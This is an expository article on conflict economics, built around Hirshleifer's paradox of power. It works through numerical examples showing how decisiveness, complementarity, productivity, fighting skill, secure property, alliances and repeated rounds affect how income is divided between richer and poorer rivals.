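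A more decisive conflict helps the richer side and hurts the poorer one, at least once the poorer side has put all its resources into fighting. In the example with 400 and 100 units, the richer side's income rises from 153 at m = 1 to 209 at m = 4 and approaches 300 as m increases further, while the poorer side's falls from 124 to 38 and then towards zero. If the two sides could influence the rules or weapons of the contest, the richer side would want a decisive contest, and the poorer side would want one in which the outcome depends little on who fights harder. Two equal sides would both want m as low as possible.

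### When the two sides need each other's production

So far the two sides' production has been added together. If s is above 1, their productive efforts complement each other, and the poorer side always produces something. At s = 2, if the richer side puts 100 units into production and the poorer side puts in none, the pool is 100. One unit from the poorer side raises it to 121. Moving that first unit to fighting is never worthwhile, so the corner equilibrium disappears.

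Exact equality disappears with it. The two best-reply equations that Heley gives for Hirshleifer's model have the same right-hand side, so their left-hand sides must be equal. That yields

(F₁/F₂)^(m+1) = (E₁/E₂)^((s−1)/s)

At s = 1 the exponent on the right is zero and the two sides fight equally hard. When s is above 1, the side that produces more also fights harder, and this must be the richer side because it has more to spend in total. The richer side already puts so much into production that its last units add little to the pool, so it fights harder. The poorer side's few productive units add a great deal, so it moves some of its effort from fighting to production.

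With m = 1 and s = 2, the equation becomes E₁/E₂ = (F₁/F₂)⁴. If resources are again 200 and 100, this equation, the budgets and one side's first-order condition together have a single solution.

| | Richer side | Poorer side |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 200 | 100 |
| Fighting effort | 80.7 | 61.0 |
| Productive effort | 119.3 | 39.0 |
| Income | 167.8 | 126.8 |

At s = 1, each side put 75 units into fighting and their incomes were equal. Now the richer side puts in about a third more than its rival and ends up with 1.32 times its income, so only the weak form of the paradox holds. The poorer side still puts a larger share of its resources into fighting, 61% against 40%.

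Conflict accounts for only a small part of the narrowing from 2 to 1.32. With s = 2 and secure property, the incomes would differ by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, because the poorer side's work is scarce and therefore well paid.

In this example, sides that depend on each other's production fight only slightly less. They devote 47% of their resources to fighting, compared with 50% when s = 1, and for two equally rich sides s makes no difference. In the passage on the tribute page, Hirshleifer called it surprising that complementarity "does not systematically favor peace". When the other side's work becomes more valuable, fighting sacrifices more output, but there is also a larger pool to fight over, and in the model the two effects nearly cancel.

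Complementarity also shifts the threshold for pulling ahead. Suppose the two sides have resources of 200 and 100, a ratio of 2, and m = 4. When s = 1, the poorer side puts all 100 units into fighting and the income ratio is about 1.86, so the richer side loses ground. When s = 2, the poorer side keeps about 7 units for production and fights with 93, while the richer side fights with 118. The income ratio rises to about 2.62, so the richer side pulls ahead.

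The new threshold is easy to find for sides that differ only slightly. At s = 2, by the equation above, a richer side with a 1% lead in fighting effort has a 2(m + 1)% lead in productive effort. A share m/(m + 1) of resources goes into fighting and the rest into production, so the richer side's lead in resources is 2 + m/(m + 1) percent. Its lead in income is m percent, which is larger than its lead in resources once m exceeds 1 + √3, or about 2.73. So when s = 2, even a tiny advantage in resources grows at some levels of decisiveness at which no advantage, however large, would grow if s were 1.

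## Richer, more productive or better at fighting

So far the two sides have differed only in how many resources they have. Real rivals also differ in how well they produce and fight with those resources, and people call a side "stronger" for any of these advantages. Each affects income differently, and a more productive side can end up with less income than an otherwise equal rival.

### One multiplier for production, another for fighting

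Suppose that each unit side 1 puts into production yields a units of income, and that each unit it puts into fighting counts as b units. For side 2 both multipliers are 1. Production is otherwise as simple as before (s = 1 and A = 1), so

I = a(R₁ − F₁) + (R₂ − F₂)

p₁/p₂ = (bF₁/F₂)^m

Moving one unit into fighting raises side 1's share at the same rate as before, m × p₁ × p₂ / F₁. The unit now costs a units of output, of which side 1 would have kept the fraction p₁. The first-order conditions become

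aF₁ = m × p₂ × I and F₂ = m × p₁ × I

Dividing one by the other gives aF₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁, and by the contest success function p₂/p₁ equals (F₂/bF₁)^m. Solving for the ratio of efforts gives F₁/F₂ = (1/(ab^m))^(1/(m+1)). Putting this back into the contest success function gives the income ratio:

I₁/I₂ = (b/a)^(m/(m+1))

Adding the two conditions also gives the size of the pool, I = (aR₁ + R₂)/(1 + m). As before, resources do not affect how the pool is divided as long as both sides produce.

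Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the case in which only productivity differs, and the same steps give the result for the fighting multiplier, b. This multiplier matches a parameter that Skaperdas and Vaidya put into the contest success function to represent better military technology or favourable geography. When m = 1 and b = 4, side 1 takes 80% if both sides put in the same effort.

The table shows two sides with 100 units each and m = 1.

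| Side 1's advantage | Fighting effort (side 1, side 2) | Pool | Income (side 1, side 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| Fights four times as well (b = 4) | 33, 67 | 100 | 67, 33 |
| Produces four times as well (a = 4) | 42, 83 | 250 | 83, 167 |
| Does both twice as well (a = b = 2) | 37.5, 75 | 150 | 75, 75 |

The better fighter ends up with twice its rival's income, not four times, because it puts only half as much effort into fighting. It holds two thirds of the pool, so it loses two thirds of every unit it diverts from production to fighting, while its rival loses one third. The pool stays at 100, so fighting skill only moves income from one side to the other. The same skill brings a larger advantage when conflict is more decisive, and at m = 2 the better fighter's income is about 2.5 times its rival's.

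The more productive side also fights half as hard as its rival, but it has no extra fighting skill to make up for this, so it ends up with half its rival's income. With secure property, it would have earned 400 and its rival 100.

Even so, a side that becomes more productive is better off than it was, although it falls behind its rival. When a rises from 1 to 4, the pool grows by 150 units, of which the rival gets about 117 and the side that improved gets the other 33. That side's income rises for any m, as long as it still produces something (F₁ is below R₁). A 1% rise in a enlarges the pool by aR₁/(aR₁ + R₂) percent and cuts side 1's share by (m/(m+1)) × p₂ percent. By the first-order condition, the gain is larger than the loss whenever F₁ is below R₁.

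If a and b rise together, their effects cancel out. A side that does everything twice as well is in the same position as one with twice the resources, so the last row of the table matches the result for 200 units against 100. As before, the effects stop cancelling once the rival runs out of resources.

### When the poorer side has nothing left

If side 2 puts everything into fighting, only side 1 produces, and the pool is a(R₁ − F₁). Side 1's condition aF₁ = m × p₂ × I then has a on both sides, so it drops out. At m = 1 what remains is

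F₁ = R₂ / (bF₁ + R₂) × (R₁ − F₁)

Multiplying out and completing the square, as in the case without multipliers, gives

p₂ = 1 / √(1 + b × R₁/R₂)

Further productivity gains therefore no longer reduce side 1's share. They enlarge the pool, and both incomes grow in proportion. Suppose side 1 has 200 units and side 2 has 100, with b = 1. As a rises from 1, side 1's share falls from 50% to about 42% at a = 1.87, where side 2 has no more resources to move into fighting, and then stays there. At a = 4, side 1's income is 214 and side 2's is 293, even though side 1 has twice the resources and four times the productivity. To match side 2's income, side 1 would need three times side 2's resources, whatever its productivity.

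In the formula for p₂, b multiplies the resource ratio, so doubling side 1's fighting skill changes the division of the pool exactly as doubling its resources would. Against a rival with 100 units, a side with 400 units that fights twice as well takes two thirds of the pool, as does a side with 800 units and skill equal to the rival's. However, the first side's income is 200 and the second's is 400.

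Fighting skill can also make a rich side's lead grow at low decisiveness. When both sides fought equally well, the lead grew only if m was above 3. At m = 1, a richer side whose rival has put all its resources into fighting extends its lead if b is larger than the resource ratio plus 2. With 300 units against 100 and b = 9, the incomes are about 205 and 48, so a threefold lead becomes more than fourfold.

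Skill on the poorer side has the opposite effect. If the poorer side fights four times as well, it has a higher income than its rival until the rival has 12 times its resources. This complicates one of Hirshleifer's examples, quoted by Caruso, of poor nomadic tribes that preyed on richer cities and empires. Hirshleifer offered them as a case of the poor having more reason to fight, but the nomads may have fought better or had few other productive uses for their time. Either would produce the same outcome in the model, so the outcome alone cannot show which explanation is right.

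### Power and pay

The result that the less productive side gains the upper hand goes back to Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*. In his model, two agents each have one unit of resources and can combine their output, and an agent's power is its chance of winning if they fight. Other things being equal, an agent has less power the more a competitive market would pay for its resources. The more powerful agent invests more in arms, as Caruso explains, so it must be the one that gives up less by doing so.

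Skaperdas found three kinds of equilibrium, which Caruso describes as full cooperation, partial cooperation and conflict. Full cooperation, where nobody arms, cannot occur with the ratio formula, because any effort at all wins everything from an unarmed rival. It can occur if shares depend on the difference between the efforts, for example through

p₁/p₂ = e^(k(F₁ − F₂))

Here an unarmed side keeps part of the pool, and k measures how much a given lead in arms is worth.

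A small example with additive production shows all three. Let each side have one unit. If the two are equally productive, neither arms as long as k is 1 or less, and each takes half of a pool of 2. Above k = 1 both arm, and at k = 2 each puts half its unit into fighting. Now let side 1 be four times as productive. Side 2 arms once k exceeds 0.4, because its arming reduces output little and the pool can reach 5. Between k = 0.4 and about k = 1.3, only side 2 arms. At k = 0.5 it puts 47% of its unit into fighting and takes 2.53 of a pool of 4.53. Side 1 accepts an income of 2 because each unit it diverted to fighting would reduce output by four units.

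This is what Skaperdas meant by saying that cooperation is consistent with domination. One side gives up fighting altogether and hands over more than half the pool, although it could resist. The example fits Caruso's summary of the general conditions. Similar productivity favours either mutual peace or mutual arming, depending on how effective arms are, while one-sided arming requires very different productivities.

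Skaperdas and Vaidya use this to criticize how economists think about pay. They imagine one person who holds fish and another who holds corn. Under secure property, the person holding the good that people value more at the margin earns more. If the two can arm and the winner takes all the fish and corn, that person has more to lose by arming, arms less and ends up with the smaller expected income. So high pay doesn't prove high productivity where people can fight over what others produce. They add that this is only a tendency, and that a better-paid person may well be the better producer.

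Their historical evidence is the long period in which lords and warriors consumed more than the peasants who fed them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use the same evidence and cite work by economists who see something similar in firms where employees gain by influencing their superiors. The pattern fits the model, but it would also fit almost any account in which armed people take from unarmed ones. Peasants were much poorer than lords, and the model on its own predicts that very unequal resources favour the richer side.

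Skaperdas and Vaidya report a 2005 result by the economist Gonzalez that people may turn down a better technology, even a free one, to avoid the strategic disadvantage it brings. They mention the water mill, which Romans used by the first century AD but which came into general use only in the eleventh. The equations above alone do not give this result, because a side that cares only about its own income in a single period always gains from higher productivity. It would refuse a better technology only if it minded its rival's larger gain, perhaps because the rival could use that income against it later.

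All of this assumes additive production. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1997), in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities*, treat a more general case and find that various improvements in a side's productivity still reduce its share, whereas larger endowments raise it. For two sides with 100 units each, m = 1 and s = 2, a fourfold advantage in productivity gives side 1 about 0.76 times its rival's income, compared with 0.5 in the additive case (s = 1). When s = 2, the rival depends less on side 1's output because its own work is valuable too, so it puts less into fighting.

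### A prize from outside

The lecture notes *Contest Models of War* include a fighting-skill multiplier, which corresponds to b, in the contest over an outside prize, with m equal to 1. Both nations then spend the same amount, and the better fighter's odds of winning equal its skill advantage. If the prize is worth 100 and one nation fights four times as well as the other, each spends 16. The better fighter wins 80% of the time and expects a net gain of 64, while its rival expects 4. With equal skill, each would spend 25 and expect a net gain of 25.

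Skill affects the outcome at any level of wealth. As with equal skill, wealth stops affecting the outcome once each nation can spend a quarter of the prize's value, and in this example 16 units each are already enough.

A side that is four times as skilled at fighting as its rival has odds of 4 to 1 in a contest over an outside prize, but only twice its rival's income when the two fight over their own production. With an outside prize, each unit of effort uses up one unit of a side's own resources, however much that side expects to win, so the better fighter has no reason to fight less than its rival.

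Budgets affect the odds again when a nation is poor compared with the prize. Suppose the poorer nation has 4 units and the prize is still worth 100. It wins 20% of the time if the two fight equally well and 10% if its rival fights four times as well. When both nations are too poor to spend what they would like, a nation's odds of winning are the ratio of its budget to its rival's, multiplied by its skill advantage. A nation with 100 units that fights twice as well is then an even match for one with 200.

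### What "smarter" could mean

Much of what people call being smarter amounts to a higher a or b. Knowing more about soils or engines raises a, and knowing where to aim, or which clause of a contract to attack, raises b. The division of income then depends on which of the two the intelligence raises. Suppose two sides have 100 units each, m = 1, and one side has a tenfold advantage in either a or b.

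| Side 1 is ten times better at | Income (side 1, side 2) | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting only | 76, 24 | 3.2 |
| Producing only | 172, 414 | 0.41 |
| Both | 537, 232 | 2.3 |

The advantage in the first row puts a side further ahead of its rival than the one in the second row, but the second gives it more income. The all-round advantage in the third row has the same effect as a tenfold lead in resources, but only a 2.3-fold lead remains after the conflict.

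*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) divides the advantages differently, into strength, motivation (how much a contestant values the prize) and cunning (bargaining skill). It lists several ways of representing strength: a multiplier on effort like b, a lower cost of effort, or a higher exponent for one side. It uses exponents, which make each side's share depend on the size of the efforts as well as their ratio. With exponents of 2 and 1, equal efforts of 10 units give the stronger side 91%, and equal efforts of 100 give it 99%.

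In a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign, the skill that counts is persuasion. Skaperdas and Vaidya model it with a contest success function that multiplies three factors to give each side's odds of winning. These are its relative output of arguments, an advantage for the side whose case is easier to prove, and the decision-maker's prior leaning. If the evidence favours one party by 4 to 1 but the judge starts out 4 to 1 against it, equal spending gives each side an even chance. Producing better arguments for the same money has the same effect as being better at fighting. A judge's bias shifts the odds in the same way, although it has nothing to do with either side's ability.

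Better prediction is harder to represent, because in a Nash equilibrium each side already expects exactly what the other does. Outside equilibrium, the model suggests that foreseeing a rival's effort adds little income. Suppose two sides have 100 units each and m = 1, and side 2 mistakenly puts 30 units into fighting instead of 50. Side 1 earns 75.1 if it foresees this and fights with 47 units, and 75.0 if it does not and fights with 50. If side 2 puts in 70, side 1 earns about 33 either way. Side 1's best effort is proportional to side 2's income, which is at its maximum in equilibrium, so a small mistake by side 2 hardly changes either one. Prediction helps more when there is something else to find out, such as a rival's hidden strength, as in the private-information contest of Hodler and Yektas.

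The model leaves out coordination because it treats each side as one actor. Hausken lets members of a group divide their resources among producing, fighting the other group and fighting one another over the group's winnings. If two united groups have 100 units each and m = 1 between them, each earns 50. If one group instead consists of two members who quarrel over their share with a decisiveness of 0.5, Hausken's payoff formula implies that the quarrel uses up 40 of their 100 units and both groups end up with 40. The payoffs are equal because the quarrelling members still match the other group's fighting effort, and their lower production shrinks the common pool that both groups fight over.

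Easier coordination therefore acts like extra resources, and the same mechanism cancels its effect. It gives a group a relative advantage only when the divided rival has stopped producing, so that any effort the rival spends on internal quarrels reduces its effort against the other group. Hausken finds that free-riding, where members leave the fighting to others, does more harm in contests over a fixed prize. In those contests, each member bears the full burden of its own effort but shares the gain.

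To include bargaining skill, the model needs an extra stage in which the sides negotiate after arming. Skaperdas and Vaidya suppose that open fighting would destroy part of the contested income. If it would destroy 20% and the two sides are equally armed, each expects 40% from a fight, and any division between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both. A good negotiator might get 60%. To get as much through fighting skill, with equal resources and m = 1, it would need to fight 2.25 times as well as its rival. Neither multiplier, nor a bargaining stage, can represent a side clever enough to change the rules of the contest, because the model takes the contest success function as given.

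## The assumptions the result depends on

Besides the contest success function, Hirshleifer's model assumes that a rival can take anything a side produces, that both sides commit their resources at the same time, and that fighting effort works at any scale. It also assumes that each side is a single actor, that fighting destroys nothing, and that both sides care only about their average income. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. The order of moves makes no difference in the basic model, while a large fixed cost of fighting can reverse the result even at m = 1.

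Unless stated otherwise, the two sides below have 200 and 100 units of resources, m is 1, production is additive, and both sides fight and produce equally well. In the unmodified model, each side then puts 75 units into fighting and earns 75.

### Output that a rival cannot reach

Some wealth is hard to steal, such as a skill or money in a foreign bank. Suppose a rival can reach only a share x of what each side produces, and the producer keeps the rest. Side 1's income is then

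I₁ = (1 − x)(R₁ − F₁) + p₁ × x × (R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂)

Fighting now costs more, because a unit moved out of production reduces output that side 1 would have kept in full. The two first-order conditions still lead to equal efforts, and at m = 1 they give

F₁ = F₂ = x(R₁ + R₂)/4

I₁ = (1 − x)R₁ + x(R₁ + R₂)/4

Each side's income is a weighted average of what it would earn if all output were secure and what it would earn if none were. If half of output is secure, each side puts 37.5 units into fighting. The richer side then earns 137.5, halfway between 200 and 75, and the poorer side earns 87.5, halfway between 100 and 75.

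When half of each side's output is secure and the resource ratio is 2, the income ratio is 1.57, so the strong form of the paradox fails but the weak form holds. At m = 1, the same is true for any secure share between 0 and 1. Partial security also lets the poorer side match the fighting effort of a much richer rival, because each side fights less. With half of output secure, it can do so up to a resource ratio of 7, compared with 3 when no output is secure.

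At higher values of m, partial security can leave the contest without a pure-strategy equilibrium. If m is 3 and a rival can reach only a quarter of output, the first-order conditions imply that each side puts 45 units into fighting, which leaves the poorer side with 67.5. It would have 75 if it did not fight and gave up the exposed quarter of its output.

The discussion so far has assumed that security takes no resources. Grossman and Kim (1995) drop this assumption in *Swords or Plowshares* by separating offensive weapons from fortifications, which people must spend resources to build. They focus on the possibility of a "nonaggressive equilibrium", in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and claims to property are fully secure. Hirshleifer's model cannot produce that outcome because the same effort serves for both defence and attack.

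In a simple example, the distinction removes the paradox altogether. Suppose both sides build walls before anyone can attack, and a unit of attack counts for only a quarter as much as a unit of wall. The first unit of attack on an output of V behind walls of H then gains V/(4H), so attacking isn't worthwhile once H is at least a quarter of V. The richer side spends 40 units on walls and produces 160. The poorer side spends 20 and produces 80. With thinner walls, either side would lose more to attack than it saved on walls. Nobody attacks, and the richer side keeps its two-to-one lead.

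### When one side moves first

If one side commits its fighting effort in full view of the other, it might be expected to gain an advantage. In Hirshleifer's model it gains nothing, as long as production is additive. Suppose side 1 leads and side 2 follows. Side 2's first-order condition makes its effort m times side 1's income, so side 1 earns most by choosing the effort that draws the largest effort out of side 2. With 200 and 100 units, side 2's best reply is

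F₂ = √(300F₁) − F₁

If side 1 moves first, its income is largest when F₁ is 75, the effort it would choose if both sides moved at once, and side 2's reply is also 75. The outcome is the same if the poorer side moves first. The same argument covers other values of m, sides that differ in productivity or fighting skill, and cases where the poorer side has run out of resources.

The order of moves does matter in a contest over an outside prize when the contestants differ in skill. In the earlier example, the prize was 100 and one nation fought four times as well as its rival. Each spent 16, and the expected net gains were 64 for the better fighter and 4 for the worse. If the better fighter goes first, it spends 25, the rival stays out, and the gains are 75 and 0. If the worse fighter goes first, it does best to spend only about 6. The better fighter then spends about 11, and the gains are about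 77 for the better fighter and 6 for the worse.

Both nations therefore prefer the weaker one to open with a small, visible effort. Glazer and Hassin's *Sequential rent seeking* analyses a similar contest among any number of firms and finds that earlier movers need not earn more than later ones. In the example, the better fighter earns slightly more by following than by leading. The paper also finds that total profits are lower when firms move in sequence, but this does not hold for these two unequal contestants, whose combined gains rise from 68 to 75 or 83.

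Moving first here means only that the rival sees the first mover's effort before choosing its own. These equations leave out surprise attacks that destroy the other side's forces before they can act.

### Weapons with a minimum cost

The contest success function depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, however small those efforts are. This assumption favors a poor contender, who in practice may be unable to afford even one warship or lawyer.

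Suppose only the resources each side puts into fighting beyond a fixed amount count in the formula. Both sides will commit that fixed amount if they can, since a side that did not would lose everything it produced. The contest is then the same as one in which each side started with that much less.

| Fixed outlay | Resources left (richer, poorer) | Income (richer, poorer) | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
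| 0 | 200, 100 | 75, 75 | 1 |
| 40 | 160, 60 | 55, 55 | 1 |
| 60 | 140, 40 | 50, 45 | 1.12 |
| 80 | 120, 20 | 54, 33 | 1.65 |
| 90 | 110, 10 | 61, 25 | 2.46 |

The strong form holds until the outlay reaches 50, half of the poorer side's resources. Above about 86, the richer side's lead grows, even though m is still 1. At 100, the poorer side has nothing left to fight with and loses whatever it produces. The richer side's income rises between the rows for 60 and 90, so once the outlay is this large, the richer side gains from further increases.

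The need for food works in the same way if a side must feed itself before any winnings arrive. If each side needs 60 units for food, the poorer one can put at most 40 into fighting instead of 75. The row for 60 gives each side's winnings on top of its food. The poorer side still nearly keeps up, because its rival also has less to fight with. It falls badly behind only when food takes up most of its resources.

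Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe another way to make scale matter, which they credit to Blavatsky. It adds a constant to the bottom of the contest success function:

p₁ = F₁ / (1 + F₁ + F₂)

The two sides' probabilities of winning no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the chance of a draw. With efforts of 1 unit each, a third of contests end in a draw, but with 100 each, only about one in 200 does. If a draw leaves both sides with what they had, a contender that can make only a small effort has little chance of changing anything.

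A side may also need a minimum income after the conflict to survive. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy, in which rivals hold resources with no authority above them, lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and incomes stay above the minimum a side needs to remain viable.

A side can gain on its rival and still fall below that minimum. In the earlier example with 400 and 100 units at m = 3, the poorer side narrows the gap but ends with only 52 units, so it is ruined if it needs 60 to survive. With 200 and 100 units at m = 2, the two sides end with equal incomes of 50, and neither survives if both need 60.

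### Alliances among the weak

Hirshleifer's contest has two sides, so a weak side has no one to ally with. Suppose instead that one side has 200 units and two others have 100 each, with m = 1. If all three fight one another, each puts about 89 units into fighting and earns about 44. If the two poorer sides merge and split their winnings without fighting over them, each of the two remaining sides puts 100 units into fighting and earns 100, so each ally gets 50 instead of 44.

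The allies gain 6 units each, but the richer side gains 56 because it now faces one rival instead of two. The allies' combined share of income falls from two thirds to a half. Everyone gains because the alliance reduces total fighting from 267 units to 200. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise find that forming groups tends to make conflict less severe, even when the members later dispute the prize among themselves. But if managing those disputes takes resources, putting everyone in a single group is generally not the efficient arrangement.

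The choice of partners can work against a strong contender for a reason unrelated to production. *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) also calls its result a paradox of power, but the mechanism is different. In the experiment, 240 participants in Wuhan played a voting game in groups of four, and any coalition with more than half of the votes won a prize. Three players had 4 votes each, and the strong player had 7 in some sessions and 9 in others. In both cases the strong player needed only one partner to win, while the three weak players could win together without the strong one.

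In one version, players voted on a coalition and the division of the prize at the same time. Strong players with 7 votes joined the winning coalition in 86% of games and those with 9 votes in 95%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another version, players first formed a coalition and then divided the prize by a vote that required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. In a coalition with one partner who has 4 votes, a player with 9 votes holds 69% of the votes and can dictate the division, while a player with 7 votes holds 64% and needs the partner's consent.

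| Strong player's votes | In the winning coalition | Average share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 7, division decided later | 93% | 47% |
| 9, division decided later | 49% | 32% |

Because of its two extra votes, the strong player lost many of its partners and about a third of its payoff. The weak players' caution was reasonable, since a weak player who joined a strong one with 9 votes received 26% of the prize on average, compared with 33% in a coalition of the three weak players. Letting players send messages before choosing partners did not help either. More than half of the strong players' stated offers were more generous than what they proposed once the coalition existed.

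Ke and colleagues chose the two-thirds rule that separates 7 votes from 9, so their experiment cannot show how often real strength crosses such a threshold. A strong player with 9 votes still received more than a weak player in the same games, averaging 32% of the prize against 22%. It did worse only in comparison with a more moderately strong player. The strong player in the experiment loses partners because it cannot commit to treating them well, whereas a rich side in Hirshleifer's model loses ground because it has so much output to lose, and would do so even if everyone trusted it.

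### Free riding inside a large group

A weaker side made up of many people also has to get them to fight. Whether free riding is a problem depends on how much of their output is secure.

Suppose the poorer side has ten members with 10 units each, who decide separately how much to contribute to the fighting and share the group's winnings equally. If the rival can take everything, no member has a reason to leave the fighting to the others. A member who works adds to the common pool and gets back a tenth of the group's share of that addition, and a member who fights gets a tenth of what the group gains. Because both returns are a tenth of the group's, the group fights with 75 units, as a single actor would.

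If half of output is secure, a member who works instead of fighting keeps half of their extra output, while the gains from fighting are still split among all ten members.

| Half of output secure | Fighting effort (richer, poorer) | Income (richer, poorer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer side acts as one | 37.5, 37.5 | 137.5, 87.5 |
| Poorer side is ten people deciding separately | 19.5, 3.6 | 207, 70 |

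The members together contribute less than a tenth of what they would as one actor. The richer side ends with almost three times the poorer side's income, and more than the 200 units it would have earned under secure property. So a divided poor side can lose ground even at m = 1, where a united one always gains. Secure output alone weakens the paradox and free riding alone has no effect on it, but together they reverse it in this example.

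### Destruction

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if fighting also destroys a fixed fraction of output, the fraction cancels out of both sides' first-order conditions, so each side fights as hard as before and the division is the same. If a fifth of output is lost, each side still puts 75 units into fighting but ends with 60 instead of 75.

A more realistic assumption is that damage rises with the amount of fighting. If the share of output destroyed equals the share of all resources spent on fighting, each side fights less, because an extra unit of effort also destroys some of the output they are fighting over. Each puts 50 units into fighting, a third of the output is lost, and each ends with about 67. Their final incomes are still equal as long as the damage depends only on total effort, since both sides face the same problem. This equality also holds for more unequal pairs, up to a resource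 ratio of 5, because the poorer side has enough resources for the smaller effort.

Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, show that if damage rises with arms, two equal sides arm more heavily to back up a bargain than they would to fight, so fighting can leave more output than a settlement does. Both sides gain from fighting only if the damage is slight at the level of fighting they choose and rises steeply beyond it. Unequal sides can also both gain. If the destroyed share is the fourth power of the share of resources spent on fighting, sides with 200 and 100 units each end with about 79 if they fight, against 75 if they arm for a settlement.

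Chang and Luo also report a 2014 experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which participants fought less often when damage depended on arms. Conflict was rarest when arms were cheap and damage rose with them, and most common when arms were cheap and damage did not depend on them.

### Risk aversion

If p is the chance of winning everything, a side's fear of ending up with nothing may change how hard it fights. Garfinkel and Skaperdas attribute the equal split partly to the assumption that neither side minds risk. They write that if this assumption fails, the side with more resources becomes the more likely winner.

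The effect of risk aversion depends on what the loser keeps. Suppose the loser gets nothing and each side values income by its square root, so that four times the income is only twice as good. Fighting shrinks the prize, but a smaller prize now deters each side less, so both fight harder. If one side has 200 units and the other has 100, each puts in 100 instead of 75 and has an even chance of winning the remaining 100. The poorer side has then used all its resources, so it could not keep the odds even if the other side were any richer. With this kind of risk aversion, the odds are even only up to a resource ratio of 2, instead of 3.

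Now suppose that half of output is secure, so the loser keeps something, and that each doubling of income counts as an equal gain. The poorer side has less to fall back on, so it is more cautious. It fights with about 33 units and the richer side with about 39, compared with 37.5 each if neither minded risk. The richer side wins 54% of the time, and the ratio of its average income to the poorer side's rises from 1.57 to 1.66. This is the effect Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, but it is small, and the poorer side still gains on the richer.

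## Repeated conflict: when an advantage grows and when it shrinks

In Hirshleifer's model, each side ends a round of conflict with an income. If the rivals live side by side for years, each uses that income to produce and fight in the next round, so the income ratio of one round becomes the resource ratio of the next. Suppose at first that each side divides its resources between producing and fighting to maximise its income from the coming round, ignoring later rounds. Suppose also that production is additive (s = 1) and that the sides differ only in their resources.

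With productivity A = 1, both sides would soon have almost nothing. At m = 1, for example, two sides with 100 units each have 50 after one round and 25 after two, and they need A = 2 to stay at 100. A higher A multiplies both incomes equally and leaves each side's best choice unchanged, so it does not affect the ratio between them, and the ratio is enough to show whether an advantage grows or shrinks.

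### Leads that die out

At m = 1, the square-root rule gives an income ratio of √(1 + r) − 1 for a resource ratio of r. A 99-fold lead falls to 9-fold after one round and 2.2-fold after two, then disappears after three. A millionfold lead lasts only two rounds longer, falling to 999, 31, 4.6 and 1.4 before it disappears.

The same thing happens at every m below 3. Each round then shrinks the richer side's lead, whatever its size, until the two incomes are equal. This takes a finite number of rounds, because once the income ratio is 1 + 2/m or lower, the next round makes the incomes equal.

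A lead can take a long time to disappear when m is only slightly below 3. At m = 2.9, a 6.8-fold lead falls to 6.5-fold in one round, so someone who saw only a few rounds might well think it permanent. At exactly m = 3, leads above eightfold shrink to eightfold and stay there, while smaller ones disappear.

### The tipping point

When m is above 3, the lead grows from one round to the next (compounding) over a range of resource ratios. At m = 4, that range runs from about 2.2 to about 235. The table follows three pairs of rivals, each starting from a different resource ratio.

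| Rounds completed | Start at 2 | Start at 3 | Start at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 757 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 606 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 506 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 389 |
| 10 | 1 | 79 | 281 |

The ratio of 2.2 is a tipping point. If the ratio starts below 2.2, the sides become equal, and if it starts above 2.2, it rises or falls toward 235. The tipping point is lower when the conflict is more decisive.

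Small differences near the tipping point have large consequences. If the sides start with 230 and 100 units at m = 4, the richer side's lead grows toward 235-fold. If an outsider gives the poorer side 10 units before the first round, the ratio falls from 2.3 to 2.09 and the lead disappears. In a less decisive conflict between sides this close, the gift would not change the division of income.

At m = 4, equal sides put 80% of their resources into fighting, so they need a productivity of A = 5 just to keep their resources constant from round to round. When one side has 235 times the resources of the other, the two together put only about 2% into fighting, so with the same productivity both grow almost fivefold each round. The ratio stays at 235, but after a few rounds the poorer side has more than it would have had if the two sides had started equal.

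### Fighting over the resources themselves

In the rounds above, the sides fight over what they have produced, whereas *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* is about fights over the resources that make production possible. Hirshleifer's examples include miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. He regarded all of these as anarchic because no authority stands above the contestants, but he insisted that anarchy in this sense "is not chaos". It can be a stable order in which each contestant holds and defends some resources.

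As mentioned earlier, it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above a minimum. A simple version shows what "low enough" could mean. Let two sides divide a fixed amount of land, and let each put a constant fraction of what it holds into fighting, φ₁ and φ₂. The contest success function divides the land again each round, so the new ratio of holdings is

r′ = (φ₁/φ₂)^m × r^m

If the two fractions are equal, each round raises the ratio of the two sides' landholdings to the power m. At m = 0.5, a 16-fold lead in land falls to 4, then 2, then 1.4. At m = 2, a twofold lead rises to 4, then 16, then 256. Leads grow only when m is above 1, compared with 3 in the fight over income.

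The difference comes entirely from how much the poorer side commits. If both sides in the fight over income spent the same fraction of their resources on fighting, the income ratio would also be r^m, and leads would grow at any m above 1. But the poorer side commits a larger fraction, sometimes everything it has, so an m above 1 is not enough to make leads grow. In the land contest each side keeps to a fixed fraction, so a side that gains land by luck also gains a proportionally larger army. If the poorer side could raise its fraction as soon as it lost ground, the order would last at a higher m.

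The fractions φ₁ and φ₂ depend on m. Suppose each side chooses the fraction that gives it the most output once the division of land has settled. The land ratio settles where r′ = r, at (φ₁/φ₂)^k, where k = m/(1 − m). Side 1's output is proportional to p₁(1 − φ₁), which is largest when φ₁/(1 − φ₁) = k × p₂. Two equal sides each hold half the land, so both choose φ = m/(2 − m).

| Decisiveness m | k | Share of land used for fighting | Output per 100 units of land |
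|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 67% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 82% | 18 |

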